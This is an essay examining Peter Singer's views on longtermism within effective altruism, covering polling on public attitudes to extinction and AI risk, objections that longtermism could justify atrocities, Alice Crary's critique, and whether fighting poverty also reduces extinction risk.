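On 30 July 2024 Singer answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. Someone asked what effective altruism was getting most wrong. "Placing too much emphasis on longtermism," Singer replied, adding that he was "not against longtermism at all". He feared that people who thought the movement was mostly about the far future would miss its most useful message, that some ways of doing good are hundreds of times more effective than others. He had the impression that effective altruists had learned this lesson, though he said he could be wrong. Although they may well talk less about the far future now, they talk more about AI.

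Wiblin had a good reply in 2019. He argued that almost anyone can help buy malaria nets, so a movement against poverty should be as large as possible, whereas reducing catastrophic risks depends more on a few people with influence over policy and on donors who do a lot of research. He wondered whether the two groups should use different names so that each could build the kind of movement it needed.

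Singer thought that might help, but he believed longtermists would also benefit from a broad movement. Many people join the animal movement because they love cats and dogs, and some later realise that far more farm animals suffer. Similarly, people who came to effective altruism to fight poverty would hear the arguments about the long-term future, and some might take up the research. The 2019 survey of effective altruists supports him, since roughly a quarter of respondents had once put global poverty first but no longer did. But newcomers could reasonably feel misled if a movement advertised malaria nets and then steered them towards AI, so the movement would have to be open about both causes.

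Singer's career suggests that an off-putting public image can sometimes help. In 1989 Germans protested against his view that parents should be able to choose euthanasia for severely disabled newborns. Sales of the German edition of *Practical Ethics*, which had been tiny, shot up, and he thinks this brought new readers to its chapters on animals and poverty. Ten years later, protests against his appointment at Princeton led an editor at the New York Times Magazine to invite him to write for it, and he chose global poverty as his subject. But this kind of attention is less useful to a movement, which needs people who want to join, than to an author, who can gain readers even among people who dislike him.

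### What do people think about extinction?

The best evidence on the appeal of preventing extinction comes from *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), which reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. About two thirds of participants thought extinction within the next century would be bad, and most of the rest thought it would be neither good nor bad.

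Asked about extinction on its own, 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. The median participant wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on it, 11 times the share that Singer defended in 2024. Extinction did much worse when 251 Americans had to rank it against seven other problems:

| Problem | Average rank (1 = most important, 8 = least) |
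|---|---|
| Healthcare | 2.6 |
| Poverty | 2.8 |
| Education | 3.5 |
| Homelessness | 4.2 |
| Law and order | 5.1 |
| Human extinction | 5.3 |
| Transport | 5.9 |
| Car crashes | 6.7 |

People disagreed more about extinction than about any other problem on the list. Their rankings of it varied more than random rankings would have, so many people must have ranked it near the top and many others near the bottom. This fits Singer's fear that focusing on extinction would narrow effective altruism's appeal, though the group that ranks it highly is not tiny.

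The median participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5% in the United States and 15% in China. But the median American thought the chance would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction became the top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In one experiment with 1,000 Americans, they first asked about half of the participants how likely a disaster that killed everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. This question made the scale of extinction more obvious and lowered the median probability at which people would put preventing extinction first from 20% to 9.5%. But the people who were asked it gave extinction no more priority over healthcare, education and other current problems than the other participants did.

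In another experiment, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Most of them mastered the method, and the researchers told them to use it in their answers. Their priorities were still almost identical to those of participants without training. The training mainly lowered estimates of the chance of extinction, with a median of 5% compared with 12% in the untrained group.

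These results should worry anyone who hopes to build a mass movement on expected value. But a short online lesson is a weak test, and this one did not include the argument about future generations. Answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) found that 183 Americans on average considered funding work on extinction risk more important than funding education, health care or social security.

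A more basic problem is that all these questions concern what society should do, whereas Singer wanted to know what would persuade people to join a movement and give away their own money. Most Americans also probably take "poverty" to mean poverty at home. One result does bear on giving, since someone who thinks an individual can do little has no strong reason to donate. Participants rated governments as the most able to reduce the risk of extinction, at 5.8 out of 7, and ordinary citizens as the least able, at 3.0.

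### Widespread worry about AI

Coleman and colleagues collected their data between 2022 and March 2024, and worry about AI is now widespread. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans are somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% want AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. But when asked to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

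Most people who fear extinction still don't treat it as urgent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), published in the online magazine The Argument, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 2% of all voters did both, so only about one in 13 of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, a share hardly higher than among everyone else.

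*The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that before the midterm elections, voters cared most about the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger from AI will stay theoretical to voters until they see it in their own lives. Data centres are more concrete, and in a poll cited by EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 72% opposed having an AI data centre in their community.

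Fear that AI will end humanity has also become more partisan. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried about it. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* now puts the figures at 61% and 44%. A movement that becomes known for this fear may find it harder to recruit conservatives, who can support malaria nets without taking sides on AI.

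Singer underestimated how many people would come to worry about AI, but he is probably still right that extinction is a weak way to recruit donors to a movement that asks them to give away a tenth of their income. The polls also weaken Wiblin's case for a small movement of experts. If AI safety depends on laws and treaties, it needs broad public support. Most voters already agree with much of what the campaigners want, so preventing extinction could be a popular political cause.

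### Could concern about extinction justify atrocities?

Singer raised a more serious worry in *The Hinge of History*, an October 2021 column. The title is Parfit's phrase for our period, in which humanity might destroy itself or learn to live on other planets. Karnofsky had argued that our descendants might start to populate the galaxy this century, and that we may be its only intelligent inhabitants. If so, people alive today could determine whether conscious beings fill the galaxy for tens of billions of years. Singer thought this sounded wild but could be true.

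Singer worried about what people might do if they believed it. Following Torres, he warned that today's problems shrink to almost nothing beside such a future, and that almost any act might seem justified if it improved our chances of reaching it. Lenin and Stalin had used Marx's vision of communism to justify their crimes, and the Nazis had used the goal of a "Thousand-Year Reich". Singer did not suggest that any current believer in the hinge of history would condone atrocities, but he pointed out that Marx never imagined that a government would terrorise people in his name.

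An expected value calculation shows why Singer was worried. If humanity's future contains 100 million billion lives, then cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion is worth 100 million lives. Someone who trusted those numbers might kill a million people to achieve the cut and believe they had done a great deal of good, even though nobody could ever check whether the risk had fallen.

Several readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected. One imagined warning the young Singer that people might use the suffering of billions of farmed animals to justify genocide. Singer would surely not have abandoned his work on animals. The same warning would apply to his drowning child argument, since a daughter's music lessons also shrink to almost nothing beside a child's life. The reader concluded that any view that ranks problems by importance could be used to excuse atrocities, and that what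 matters is whether its supporters reject violence. The reader had never seen a prominent existential risk researcher recommend violence.

That is a good reply, although the danger seems greater with extinction. An animal campaigner can check whether hens have left their cages, and the number of hens limits the benefit the campaigner can claim. Someone who harms people for the sake of the next billion years can claim almost any benefit and will never have to test that claim against evidence.

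Another reader pointed out that a view can be dangerous and still be true. If longtermism is dangerous, people who believe it should be careful about how they discuss it in public, but the danger gives them no reason to stop believing it. The reader added that warnings can also do harm, because people who associate concern for future generations with the Nazis may do less for those generations.

A third suggested an absolute rule against committing atrocities, even to prevent worse ones. Longtermists can adopt this rule and still consider extinction the most important problem. Singer can't easily recommend it to them because he rejects absolute rules himself. His own utilitarianism is therefore open to much the same objection.

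A related argument does concern whether the view is true. If a theory implies that it would be right to kill a million people to cut extinction risk by one in a billion, many of us would conclude that something is wrong with the theory or its figures. The problem may be the figures. If the risk is a constant 20% each century, as Thorstad assumes, the same cut is worth only about 40 lives, so the theory would no longer justify killing a million people for it.

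### Crary's criticism

The philosopher Alice Crary thinks Singer does not go far enough. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) agrees that longtermists have few safeguards against the reasoning he fears. But she thinks they do harm even when nobody breaks the law, and she calls the suspected fraud at FTX a "sideshow".

Climate change is Crary's main example. Ord wrote that 13 degrees of warming would be a global calamity but not an existential catastrophe, and MacAskill guessed that some people would survive 15 degrees. Crary objects that their focus on whether anyone would survive makes huge numbers of deaths seem less urgent. Many of those who suffer most belong to racialised and Indigenous groups that are vulnerable because of past injustice. She also complains that Ord and MacAskill consider cleaner energy, geoengineering and agreements to cut emissions, but do not question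 the economic system that made their donors rich.

Singer would respond to the movement's focus on extinction by returning to poverty and education. Crary thinks this would leave the main fault in place, because effective altruists and longtermists both try to measure from an impartial standpoint how much well-being each action produces. She argues that nobody can understand an injustice this way, because understanding it requires knowing the history of the institutions that keep people poor or powerless. She also thinks it is a mistake to ask in the abstract whether creating more happy people makes the world better, so she considers the longtermists' calculations meaningless.

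Effective altruists had already answered an earlier version of this criticism. In a 2018 chapter that Crary cites, Singer and the philosopher Jeff Sebo argued that effective altruists can also assess social movements and use evidence from fields such as sociology. In his 2024 answers, Singer said he would like more effective altruists to look for structural changes that are feasible and likely to make a difference. MacAskill presents longtermism as extending the movements for civil rights and women's suffrage to future people. He has also written that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business. Crary calls this empty rhetoric because MacAskill then advises readers to donate to effective non-profits.

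Crary is right that a movement devoted to measurement can neglect what is hard to measure. But a donor with $5,000 still has to choose between, say, malaria nets and a campaign for Indigenous land rights, and knowing the history of both problems is not enough to decide between them. Her objection to counting future people also does not answer the newer case for AI safety, which can rest on the danger to people already alive. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, the poorest people in the world face the same risk as everyone else.

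Her point about power is stronger. Rich donors get tax exemptions for their giving but answer to almost nobody for how they spend the money. This is also true of donors to malaria charities, but it matters more when some donors made their fortunes from the AI companies that safety groups are supposed to watch.

### Does fighting poverty protect the future?

At the end of his column, Singer recommends reducing extinction risk in ways that also help people now and in the near future. This is a sensible preference, and stockpiling masks or cleaning indoor air would satisfy it. If it were a strict rule, it would exclude tracking asteroids, which Singer supports.

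He then makes a much bolder claim. If this century really is decisive, he writes, education and a way out of poverty are "as likely to move things in the right direction" as nearly any other project. If it is not, the help will still have been worth giving. His reasoning is easiest to see in a table:

| | This century is decisive | This century is not decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Education and escape from poverty | People are better off, and the risk may fall | People are better off |
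| Work aimed directly at extinction | The risk may fall | Much of the benefit disappears |

The argument that fighting poverty is the safe choice works only if fighting poverty reduces extinction risk about as much as direct work does. Singer's wording obscures this condition, because "as likely" refers to the chance of helping and leaves out the size of the effect. Two projects might each have a 60% chance of reducing the risk, but one could reduce it a thousand times as much as the other.

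For Singer to be right about the size as well, several things would have to be true:

- People with more money and education would have to make humanity safer, for instance by choosing better governments or fighting fewer wars.
- They would have to do so in time. A child who starts school in 2026 will be 10 or 11 in the early 2030s, when the forecasters MacAskill cites expect AI to match humans at essentially all mental work.
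- These benefits would have to outweigh the dangers of growth, since richer and better-educated countries also develop dangerous technology faster.
- Direct work would have to achieve no more per dollar.

The last condition is the hardest to believe, as another of Singer's readers on the forum pointed out. It would be surprising if projects chosen for their effect on poverty were also the best protection against rogue AI. Asteroids are the clearest case, since anyone who wanted to prevent a collision would pay for telescopes rather than schools.

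A hypothetical example shows how much Singer's claim requires. Suppose that spending $1 billion on malaria nets would save about 200,000 people, or one in every 41,000 people alive, and, generously, that this would lower the risk of extinction from AI in the same proportion. Direct work would be better at preventing extinction if $1 billion spent on it lowered the risk by more than one part in 41,000. Nobody has measured how much it would lower the risk, but that is a small reduction to require from $1 billion, which is more than half of what AI safety funders expect to give this year.

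A donor might still prefer the nets. If $1 billion of AI safety work removed one part in 10,000 of the risk, it would save 82,000 living people in expectation. The nets would save about 20,000 by reducing the risk, and another 200,000 by preventing malaria. In that case Singer would be wrong that fighting poverty is as good a way to prevent extinction, but right about where to send the money, at least if future generations don't count.

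The philosopher Dustin Crummett (2022) gives a more cautious defence in *Living in the Hinge of History*. He agrees that some people should work directly on AI and biotechnology, but thinks that useful work in these fields is limited and that many of us lack the talents for it. For most people, the best way to help the future may be to build fairer societies and help others realise their potential, so that later generations can cope better with crises. If he is right, longtermists need not neglect the poor, and may have even more reason to help them.

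His point about talent applies much better to careers than to donations, because someone who can't do AI research can pay someone who can. The limit on useful work is also less obvious than it was in 2022, now that Coefficient alone expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in a year, though more spending doesn't prove that the additional projects are good.

Judging aid by its effect on the far future could also lead to conclusions Singer would dislike. In his thesis, Beckstead argued that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important for humanity's future than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries tend to be more innovative and productive. Crary condemns this argument as reinforcing a racist strain in longtermist thinking. Beckstead later added a note denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and saying that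 public health work should generally put worse-off countries first.

The difference in cost is a strong reason to save lives in poor countries. If saving a life costs $5,000 in a poor country and $1 million in a rich one, saving the life in the rich country would have to benefit the future 200 times as much before a donor should prefer it. Still, Singer's case for helping the poorest is much safer when it depends on how much they benefit rather than on how helping them affects the future.

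### If we know very little

Singer's claim seems stronger if nobody can tell which projects reduce extinction risk. Christian Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* examines the objection that effects on the far future may be nearly impossible to predict. If they are, an action's expected value might depend mainly on its near-term effects, however much the far future matters.

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, hoping to make AI safer. OpenAI went on to become a leader in the race to build more powerful systems, and it is still hard to say whether the grant reduced the danger or increased it. Someone who thinks most direct work has such uncertain effects could reasonably choose education, because its benefits to pupils are much easier to see.

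But this uncertainty also applies to education. In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen point out that even our most mundane decisions could greatly affect the long-term future, and we often have no idea how. A school might educate someone who prevents a pandemic or someone who starts one. If we know nothing about the long-term effects of either project, we have no reason to think they are equally good for the future. We can only set those effects aside and choose the project that does more good now.

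We are also less ignorant about some risks, as Singer accepts for asteroids and nuclear war. His claim is most plausible for AI, but even there a mandatory safety standard for companies seems more likely than a primary school to help within ten years.

### Truth and strategy

In 2024 a reader asked Singer whether there was a principled place to stop following expected value before it led to extreme conclusions, such as the overwhelming importance of tiny animals or of reducing extinction risk. Singer said he did not have a good answer and that his own was "more pragmatic than principled". He referred the reader to his earlier comments on the movement's image.

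Singer often separates what is true from what is wise to campaign for. He now thinks it more likely that some insects can suffer, but he warns animal campaigners not to talk about insects while most people barely care about chickens. He opposes campaigns for open borders because he thinks they help elect politicians like Donald Trump, not because free movement would be bad in itself.

Singer's remarks about the public face of effective altruism are also strategic advice. They give organisations a reason to put malaria nets on their home pages, but they don't help a donor decide where to send $5,000, since nobody will join or leave the movement because of one private gift. His warning about atrocities is mostly strategic too. A donor can take it seriously by refusing to excuse violence or fraud, and still give all their donations to AI safety.

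Of Singer's three claims, only the one about poverty and education concerns what would reduce the risk, and it is the least convincing. A better argument for persuading that donor to choose malaria nets would be that we know the nets save lives and do not know whether the safety work will.
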